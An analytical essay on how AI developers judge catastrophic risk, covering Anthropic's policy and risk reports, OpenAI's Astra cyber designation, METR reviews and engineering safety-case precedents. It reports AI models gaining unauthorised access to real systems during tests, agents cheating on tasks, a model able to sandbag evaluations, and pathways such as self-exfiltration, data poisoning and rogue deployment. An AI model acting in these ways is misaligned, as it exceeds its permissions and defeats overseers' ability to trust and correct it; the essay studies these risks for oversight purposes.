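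Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls. The cannot-rule-out standard is weaker when a company applies it to itself, because the more a finding of danger would hurt the company, the more it wants to believe that it has ruled the danger out.

Anthropic's new policy recommends that any AI developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument, using evidence of its choice, that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. It promises to delay development to make such an argument only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

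In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to make a positive case for safety at the old, lower research threshold. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later came to think that being honest about constraints was better than making a commitment the company would not keep.

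The two changes are easier to judge separately. Asking for an argument can raise the standard of evidence, because a developer has to explain why its tests are good enough instead of just reporting that the model failed them. But removing the commitment to pause means a weak argument has fewer consequences.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Broadly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had only expert opinion and a few days of preliminary test results, but it began to act as though the model might be that capable.

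OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and better protected the model against theft. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, including during everyday internal work. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development and release would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

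OpenAI was already dealing with the July breach of Hugging Face, which involved a different model. Immediately after the breach, it had stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring.

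The two-week pause included some of Astra's training, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the Hugging Face incident and says its purpose was to harden training systems. The company's statements do not fully separate the incident from the Astra finding as causes. On 18 August, OpenAI had cited both as reasons for slowing down. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

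OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for inference, meaning running the monitored models rather than training them. The percentage is relative to that compute, not to all of the company's computing. The estimate covers the whole expanded monitoring system, not just the Astra decision.

OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but put no dollar figure on the delays. Forlini reports that outside experts estimated a cost of $4 million to $15 million, but only for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack.

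By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. During this test, Astra also found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that, when someone opened a web page, escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

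OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. In the company's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all of customers' tool-using work with Astra for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI warned that the checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks that seem unrelated to security.

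Twenty-five days passed between the announcement that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level and the finding that Astra had reached it. A company that waited for proof would probably have come to the same conclusion that much later, and until then it would have used the model internally with only the controls it had added after Hugging Face.

In biology, the two rules have led to different conclusions for far longer, because the decisive test is much harder to run. A working attack on a browser demonstrates the capability directly, and researchers can run it safely in a sealed environment, but they cannot ethically ask novices to make a pandemic virus to see whether a model helps.

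### A burden that grows with the risk

Anthropic's current policy has a rule between these two extremes for catastrophic sabotage by a misaligned AI system. The developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, but the amount of evidence needed depends on how hard the risk is to rule out. While the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can be fairly simple and rely mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes "harder to rule out", the developer will probably need more evidence.

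The developer of a model that reviews an AI company's code might at first argue that the model could not hide a flaw through several rounds of checking because it loses track of long plans. If a later model does not have that limitation, the developer would need other evidence, such as human review of the model's changes, limits on its access, monitoring of its behaviour, or tests showing that it has no tendency to deceive people. Anthropic recommends also considering, once AI can automate most research, whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

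The main advantage of this graded rule is that no single threshold takes a developer from almost no obligations to a halt in development. Admitting that a risk is plausible doesn't immediately impose a huge burden, so developers have less reason to deny it. The rule also addresses the complaint that a plausible story alone can lead to restrictions, since here such a story requires only a short argument.

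But Anthropic gives this rule only for misalignment, and only among its recommendations for the industry. It does not say how to tell when a risk has become more than merely plausible, so a developer could keep using the simple argument after it has stopped being true. To avoid this, the developer could name in advance the inability that the argument depends on and test regularly whether the model still has it. In the code review example, the simple argument would stop being true once the model could keep track of a long plan.

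### A standard that could cover every strong model

Critics of the cannot-rule-out standard can argue that it will eventually apply to every strong model. As models improve, they pass all the quick tests, and then nobody can rule out that they are dangerous. The standard then restricts all capable models, dangerous or not, because the tests are too poor to distinguish them.

Sandbagging could make this worse. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being caught.

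The standard can also fail to convince outsiders. Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky expects that if one company slowed down because of such evidence, most people would see it as "crying wolf".

The standard has not required stronger safeguards for every model so far. In May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it found that Claude Sonnet 4 was not close to the threshold and ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards for Opus 4. But Anthropic's difficulties less than a year later suggest the critics are right that the standard is coming to cover more models.

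Defenders of the standard reply that the alternative is to wait for harm. That isn't always true, since OpenAI proved that Astra was dangerous before releasing it. The argument is much more persuasive for biological weapons, because newer models keep coming out before laboratory trials of older ones are finished, so the first clear evidence that a current model is dangerous could be an attack.

It can be reasonable to apply a safeguard to every strong model, just as every car has seat belts though nobody has shown that its driver will crash. Whether doubt alone justifies a safeguard depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. A filter on a narrow range of biological topics uses some computing and annoys some researchers, so a company can reasonably install one because of doubt alone. Even so, Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether the ASL-3 filters justified all the effort that went into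 them. Stopping development for a year is far more burdensome, and doubt that applies equally to every competitor's model is a weak reason for one company to stop alone.

The objection therefore works best against expensive measures that follow automatically from an unclear test. It is much weaker against cheap measures that a company can reverse. People who find current standards too loose can accept this and still argue that if nobody can rule out a catastrophe from any of the leading models, all the developers have reason to slow down together.

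## How does a safety case decide which scenarios need an answer?

Operators of oil platforms, chemical plants and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, and Anthropic now recommends them to AI developers. To write one, a developer lists the hazards and then argues that each is under control. If a scenario isn't on the list, nobody gathers evidence on it or argues about it, so the developer has made much of the decision about plausibility by the time the list is finished.

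### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The main claim of a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe. Its writers divide this into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keep dividing until they can support each claim with evidence such as a test result, a calculation or an inspection record. They also look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence worthless. When they find one, they can rebut it, change the system, or record it as a remaining doubt.

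Suppose a company writes a safety case about the novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Its top claim is that releasing the model will not significantly raise the chance that such a person succeeds. That claim rests on three others: the filters block nearly all dangerous answers, the company notices and bans people who keep trying, and nobody can steal the model and run it without filters. As evidence for the filters, the company reports that paid testers spent months trying to get past them and failed. One defeater is that a patient attacker might split a dangerous question into twenty harmless ones, which the testers never tried. The company could ask them to try it, or build a filter that examines whole conversations.

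A safety case could address every defeater of this kind and still omit an employee who has legitimate access to the unfiltered model and passes its answers to a friend. The three smaller claims support the top claim only if there is no other serious route to the harm. That condition is also a claim that needs evidence, but safety cases often leave it unstated.

Engineers can look for missing routes systematically. In a hazard and operability study, a team works through the drawings of a chemical plant pipe by pipe, applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, pressure and temperature. For "reverse flow", the team asks what would happen if a failed pump let solvent run back into a storage tank, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. The method works because the drawings show every pipe. Nobody has a comparable drawing of what a large AI model can do, so an AI safety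 case depends more on imagination and past incidents.

### From oil platforms to AI models

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and British regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. Earlier rules had mostly specified which equipment to install. An operator could comply with each rule without working out whether a single fire could disable the control room and trap the crew.

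Researchers began adapting the method to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The same year, the British government's AI Safety Institute began developing templates for AI safety cases.

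Anthropic tried the method on its own deployed models a year later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman called the report the first document from a leading AI company that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control. Anthropic has since made such reports a regular part of its policy.

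### Eight pathways, and everything else

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part comes closest to a full safety case. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally.

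Anthropic identifies eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- deliberately undermining particular safety projects
- hiding flaws in code that would help later misaligned models
- poisoning the data used to train future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running inside the company for a long time without permission
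- undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic treats the total risk as the sum of three parts: the risk from naturally arising misalignment that acts through these eight pathways, the risk from natural misalignment that acts through any other pathway, and the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI system has deliberately engineered. Many safety cases omit the second part. Anthropic deserves credit for including it, because readers can then dispute it.

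Anthropic then divides the risk from the listed pathways according to the kind of misalignment. Some is known, meaning the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, which means it appears across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means it appears under conditions narrow enough that training and testing could miss them. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

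risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic mostly describes these quantities in words. It rates the chance of known misalignment as high, because it has seen examples, but the expected harm as low. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but says safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It is less sure that it would have noticed context-dependent misalignment, but argues that models still cannot complete all the steps a catastrophe would require.

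Much of this depends on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If Claim 1 is true, the absence of worrying evidence is some evidence of safety. If it is false, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail. Several quantities in the formula can also be wrong at the same time. The company might have underestimated the chance of hidden misalignment because its tests missed it, and overestimated how well its safeguards work because they would miss the misalignment too.

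The argument about repeated attempts has a similar weakness. Anthropic reasons that a model would probably have to try a harmful action several times, that some attempts would happen where the company is monitoring, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of detection, the company would have about a 97% chance of noticing at least one of five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵). But if the same flaw in monitoring hid every attempt, the chance could be close to zero. The 97% figure is correct only if detection failures are independent, which is part of what Claim 1 is meant to establish.

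### How the unlisted term can dominate

The calculation below shows why it matters how Anthropic treats the pathways it has not listed. The numbers are invented, but they roughly follow Anthropic's wording where it gives any. The unit of harm is one catastrophe, so an expected harm of 0.05 means a 5% chance of one catastrophe if nothing intervenes.

| Source of risk | Chance it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Fraction safeguards miss | Catastrophes per 100,000 |
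| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known misalignment | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Pathways nobody listed | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Engineered on purpose | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **57** |

The listed pathways contribute 6 of the 57, and the unlisted ones contribute 50, or 88% of the total. If the company eliminated nine-tenths of the risk from every listed pathway, the total would fall by less than 10%. With everything else unchanged, the unlisted pathways would contribute no more than the listed ones only if the chance of misalignment acting through a missing pathway were at most 0.6%. That would require 99.4% confidence that the list had no such gap, which is a lot for a list limited to what a group of people thought of.

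The table shows that low estimates for the listed pathways aren't enough to establish a low total, though someone else could choose numbers that make the unlisted term tiny. It also shows the value of safeguards that don't depend on the pathway, such as limiting what a model can access. If these cut the fraction that gets through on unlisted pathways from 0.5 to 0.1, the total drops from 57 to 17 without anyone identifying a new pathway.

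The same table shows how much depends on Claim 1. Suppose a model can hide its behaviour, so that the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is really 0.02 instead of 0.001, and safeguards stop none of the harm. The figure in that row rises fortyfold, from 2.5 to 100, because the two errors multiply.

### Is the threat modelling sufficient?

In Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that the risk from unlisted pathways is low. Its argument is essentially that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that these eight pathways cover the possibilities they could find. They argue that each pathway is unlikely or that the company would detect and stop it.

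In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects Claim 7. Software developers test a program on examples they didn't use to build it, because success on familiar examples is weak evidence of success on new ones. Similarly, Mowshowitz argues, having an answer to eight pathways would be good evidence about a ninth only if Anthropic hadn't thought specifically about how to handle the eight. Anthropic had, and a model that causes a surprise will probably not choose a pathway the company prepared for.

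The objection is sound, but it would apply to almost any list. A more demanding version of Claim 7 could include an estimate of how many pathways are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two teams could likewise list pathways without consulting each other. If one team found eight and the other found six, with four in common, then the second team found half of the first team's list. Assuming that it also found about half of all pathways, there would be about twelve, of which the teams had found ten. The estimate would probably be too low, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things, but it would give reviewers a specific number to debate.

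Some omissions from the list are deliberate. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), written for the model Mythos Preview, excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse from its threat model. The August report likewise concentrates on harm that a model causes on purpose. Misuse for chemical and biological weapons gets its own chapter, but cyberattacks do not. Nobody could write a useful safety case about everything an AI model might do wrong, so some narrowing is needed. However, Mowshowitz points out that most of the harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face breach was incidental. Models disrupted OpenAI's own training systems while pursuing their tasks, with no sign that they meant to. Such disruption could harm safety research as much as deliberate sabotage, and the eight pathways would not clearly cover it.

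### Why "very low" became "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a later system card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

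None of this is an obvious example of the eight pathways, since the models weren't undermining safety research, escaping or helping their successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but raised it to "low" as a precaution. In effect, a surprise from outside the list made Anthropic less confident in the whole argument. That is sensible, but it suggests the company did not fully trust its case that the risk from unlisted pathways was low.

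The incidents are also evidence about whether the company would notice a serious problem. Anthropic found the first three only after searching about 141,000 test transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, months before the rating changed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. This makes another overlooked incident of this kind less likely, but it is weaker evidence about harms the searchers did not know how to recognise.

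Raising the rating had few consequences for Anthropic. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic has not published a definition that separates "very low" from "low", so outsiders can't check which rating the evidence supports.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the 2025 pilot. In May 2026, it published its review of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

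Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and had found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

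METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked a scenario in which its models greatly sped up research before they could do all of it. Anthropic had argued that the models could not fully automate research. But the danger in this threat model comes from progress too fast for people to manage, so a company could face much of that danger while still employing all its researchers. Evidence that the models could not replace researchers would not have addressed this scenario.

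In its August report, Anthropic treated its threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress, as an early warning. It worries most about a far more extreme outcome, in which effective scale increases between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR had been asking Anthropic to include faster research among the scenarios it considered.

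METR had much more access for the November review, including to a private version of the report. But its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but not much of the reasoning behind it.

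In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess was that the risk from misalignment was "low", which matched Anthropic's rating. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

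In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the reviewers accepted the argument from inability and were much less persuaded by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. The rating may not last, because an argument from inability weakens as models improve. The review was also fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

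### Means, motive and opportunity

METR has also written its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR examined one scenario, a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission.

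METR asked whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to start a rogue deployment despite the company's safeguards. Since all three are necessary, a company could argue that it is safe by showing that any one of them is absent. This approach avoids the false precision of multiplying numbers that nobody knows, and it helps reviewers see what a reassuring conclusion depends on.

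URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary of the findings, reports that the agents of February and March plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment. They could complete some tasks that would take a person two days or more. They cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks, and METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. Cheating shows that agents sometimes disregard what their developers want, but it is weak evidence that they want to operate independently. An agent that fakes a test result to finish a task may have no goal beyond that task. METR's word "plausibly" therefore seems right for motive, because the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

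METR excluded indirect undermining of human control. An AI system could do this without starting a rogue deployment, for example by giving officials subtly misleading advice or doing poor safety research that its developers trust. Anthropic has pathways for both, but METR could compare agents across four companies, which Anthropic could not. Reading both reports would give a more complete list of scenarios than reading either one, but no assurance that the list was complete.

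METR also chose to assess whole companies, whereas companies have usually assessed each model when they release it. In its June 2026 progress report, METR argues that periodic company-wide assessments are much more promising for misalignment. For example, Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so a rule that required a safety case only at release would never have applied to it, even though it was one of the company's most capable models and Anthropic's own researchers were using it.

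### The Nimrod criticism

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed a military air crash. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

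In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. The people who wrote the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work. The list included a fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft, but the assessors wrongly treated the risk as tolerable, so listing every hazard would not have been enough.

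AI companies have strong reasons to make the same mistake. A developer that writes its own safety case has usually spent a great deal on the model, and its staff use the model every day without disaster. METR's May review describes a problem similar to the one in the Nimrod case, in that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion. The important difference is that METR had tested the model and had reasons to agree that the conclusion was probably right. But a company that reaches a correct conclusion on poor evidence may use the same methods for its next model, when the conclusion could be wrong.

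A written argument still gives critics something definite to attack. METR could find the miscounted answer because Anthropic had described its survey, and could see that faster research was missing because Anthropic had explained what it meant by automation. Mowshowitz could go through the eight claims and say which he accepted. Nobody could have done any of this if Anthropic had published only "very low". The criticism also had some effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses changes that Anthropic planned to make to the public version of its February report.

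The reply is convincing only if a competent, independent reviewer reads the argument, can see the evidence, and is free to say that the argument fails. Limited access to evidence can by itself make a review less useful. Readers outside METR, for example, cannot check the redacted evidence on automated research. Anthropic's August report includes a section on its limitations and a review by Claude, which raised a concern that training might have made the company's alignment tests less informative. Claude is a useful additional reader, but it cannot provide independent assurance about a risk that comes from Claude models.

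Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for what could go wrong. An AI developer could apply this by paying a separate team to write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous, giving it the same evidence as the safety-case team, and publishing both documents. The separate team would have a reason to look for a ninth pathway, whereas the safety-case team makes more work for itself each time it finds one.

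## How do engineers decide which accidents are credible?

Engineers cannot protect a reactor, a dam or an airliner against everything that might happen to it, so they have to choose which accidents to design for, known as the design basis. They have two main ways of choosing. They can pick one very severe event without working out its probability, or they can estimate how often each event would happen and exclude those rarer than a screening cut-off.

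### One accident to cover the rest

Early American reactor regulators tried to avoid judging which accidents were credible. Under a 1950 rule of thumb, they assumed that a reactor's radioactive contents could escape and relied on an empty zone around the reactor to protect the public. The zone's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts of heat. A reactor producing 3 million kilowatts, about the size that later became common, would have needed a 17-mile radius.

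Few power companies could have bought that much land near the cities they served, so companies proposed to enclose reactors in strong, nearly airtight buildings. Regulators then had to decide which accidents the buildings should contain, and they settled on the "maximum credible accident". Under siting rules from 1962, applicants had to assume a release at least as hazardous as any credible accident could cause. For water-cooled reactors, this usually meant assuming that the largest cooling pipe broke completely. Applicants assumed that all of the radioactive noble gases, half of the iodine and 1% of the solids escaped from the fuel into the building, which then leaked slowly. They calculated the dose to someone at the site boundary, but not the chance that the pipe would break.

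The assumed accident involved severe damage to the fuel but left the containment building intact. By the late 1960s, engineers had realised that if emergency cooling failed in a large reactor, the core could melt and breach the building, so the assumed accident was the "maximum" only if the cooling worked.

Dam engineers still use bounding events. To find the probable maximum flood, hydrologists take the heaviest storms on record in a region, move them on paper to the river basin above the dam, and raise their moisture to the most that the air there could hold. They then calculate how much water would reach the reservoir. The maximum credible earthquake is the largest that geologists think a known fault could produce. One widely used formula gives a magnitude of about 7.1 for a fault that could rupture along 60 kilometres. Neither method requires engineers to estimate how often the event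 would happen, which helps because no river has records long enough to show how large a once-in-100,000-years flood would be.

But a "maximum" depends on current knowledge. Geologists can miss a fault, and warmer air holds more water. In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies recommended replacing the idea of a physical upper limit on rainfall with a depth of rain that has an extremely low yearly probability. This moves dam design towards the second method.

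Owners of US chemical plants have to model two accidents. For the first, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011) fix nearly every assumption. The owner of a tank holding 90 tons of chlorine under pressure must assume that all of it escapes at ground level in ten minutes, normally on the hottest day of the past three years. The owner must also assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and air that mixes so little that the gas hardly disperses. The owner may assume that a wall limits the release if the wall would survive the accident, but may not assume that pumps or workers would help. The owner then calculates how far the gas would travel before thinning to a set concentration and estimates how many people live within that distance.

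The second accident must be more likely than the first but still reach people outside the fence if any such accident could. For example, a hose might split while a lorry is unloading. For this accident, the owner may assume ordinary weather and include the effect of safety equipment that has to switch on.

The worst case under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules isn't the worst accident that could happen. In *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated*, EPA explains that owners need only count the largest single tank or pipe, even if it is connected to another tank through a closed valve. But in an early paper, *The development of alternative case scenarios for hazard analyses under §112(r)(7)*, Woodward-Clyde Consultants expected the worst-case rules to overstate the effects of most releases.

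Both can be true because the rules don't require a plant to survive its worst case. They use the worst case mainly for sorting plants and for disclosure. A plant's owner faces lighter duties if the gas would not reach anywhere the public goes and the plant has had no release that caused serious harm off the site in five years. Campaigners can use the results too. In their objection to changes that EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed in February, Earthjustice and other groups wrote that more than 177 million Americans live in a worst-case zone. That figure is a poor guide to how many people an accident would hurt, because it includes people in every direction from each plant, and the wind would carry a cloud of gas in only one.

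### One in ten million a year

The second method is to set a probability threshold. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff which accidents at nearby factories, railways and military sites a nuclear plant had to be designed for. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Potential Accidents*, the design basis should include any type of accident whose chance of exposing the public to radiation above the siting guidelines is more than about one in ten million per year (10⁻⁷). This threshold applies to realistic estimates. If the data are too poor to make a realistic estimate, the NRC will accept a deliberately pessimistic one of about one in a million (10⁻⁶), provided that reasonable arguments show the true figure to be lower. In later guidance, the NRC acknowledges that nobody can give accurate rates for "unprecedented potential hazards" and leaves it to judgment whether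 they are acceptable.

The NRC's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010) applies the cut-off to planes that might crash into a reactor. If the plant is far enough from air traffic, nobody has to calculate anything. For example, a plant 8 miles from an airport passes that part of the test if the airport handles fewer than 32,000 take-offs and landings a year. For a plant under or near an airway, one way to estimate the yearly chance of a crash is:

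P = C × N × A / w

C is the chance that an aircraft crashes per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year, A is the effective area of the plant in square miles, and w is the width of the airway in miles. In the formula, a crashing plane is equally likely to come down anywhere across the airway, so a wider airway lowers the risk to any one building. A includes the ground where a plane could hit and then skid into the plant.

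The NRC has used 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for C with commercial aircraft. An area of 0.01 square miles is realistic, since the NRC reports 0.0095 for the Millstone 3 plant in Connecticut. With an airway 10 miles wide, the results are:

| Flights a year | Chance of a crash per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ (once in 50 million years) | Screened out |
| 250,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ (once in 10 million years) | On the line |
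| 500,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ (once in 5 million years) | Kept |

If the hazard stays in the design basis, the NRC's staff specify an aircraft by its weight and speed, and the reactor must still be able to shut down safely after the impact and fire. But 2 × 10⁻⁷ is close enough to the threshold that an engineer could argue for excluding the hazard, since the formula gives an upper bound if the inputs are cautious, and some crashes would release no radiation. The NRC says a more detailed analysis may be necessary for airways with more than 100 flights a day, which covers every row of the table.

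Even in a field with decades of records, crash rates can also make a real risk look like zero. Near airports, the NRC uses rates that depend on the distance from the end of the runway. For US airlines, the rate falls from 16.7 fatal crashes per square mile for every 100 million movements in the first mile to 0.27 between 4 and 5 miles. It is zero from 5 to 8 miles, then rises to 0.14 between 8 and 9. Airliners have to cross the 5-to-8-mile band to reach the next one, so the zero almost certainly means only that no crash in the data happened to occur there.

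### One in a billion an hour, and no single failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises that each catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should have an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, that limit equals about three in a million per year, which is 30 times the NRC's annual cut-off.

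The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. Checking the combined risk of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one to occur once per billion hours.

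Dividing up a total in this way helps account for risks that are small individually but large together, which screening can miss. The NRC adds together the risks from all nearby air traffic, but it applies its cut-off to each type of accident separately, so 50 types that each fall just below the cut-off could together total nearly 50 times as much. An analyst could even screen out a large risk by splitting it into enough small scenarios. The FAA's number has the same weakness if an aircraft has many more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, although the agency says experience in service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable.

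In addition to the numerical limit, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They can make an exception only if any experienced person would agree that the failure would not happen, and they may not use probabilities to argue this. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent.

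The independence requirement matters because a tiny probability usually comes from multiplying larger ones. If two control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is well within the limit. But if 1% of those failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or the same software error, both will fail about once in 10 million hours. That rate is 1,000 times the first estimate and 100 times the limit.

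A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules for cases where, after a hidden failure, one more failure would cause a catastrophe. In a simple case, if the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of already being broken, the main system must fail no more than once in a million hours.

In some cases the FAA does not use a numerical probability. It does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, and it requires particular design features for some evacuation equipment because evacuations have too many possible causes. It also accepts that nobody can test every state of complex software, so developers have to follow a disciplined process of writing, checking and tracing requirements, which is more demanding when a malfunction would do more harm.

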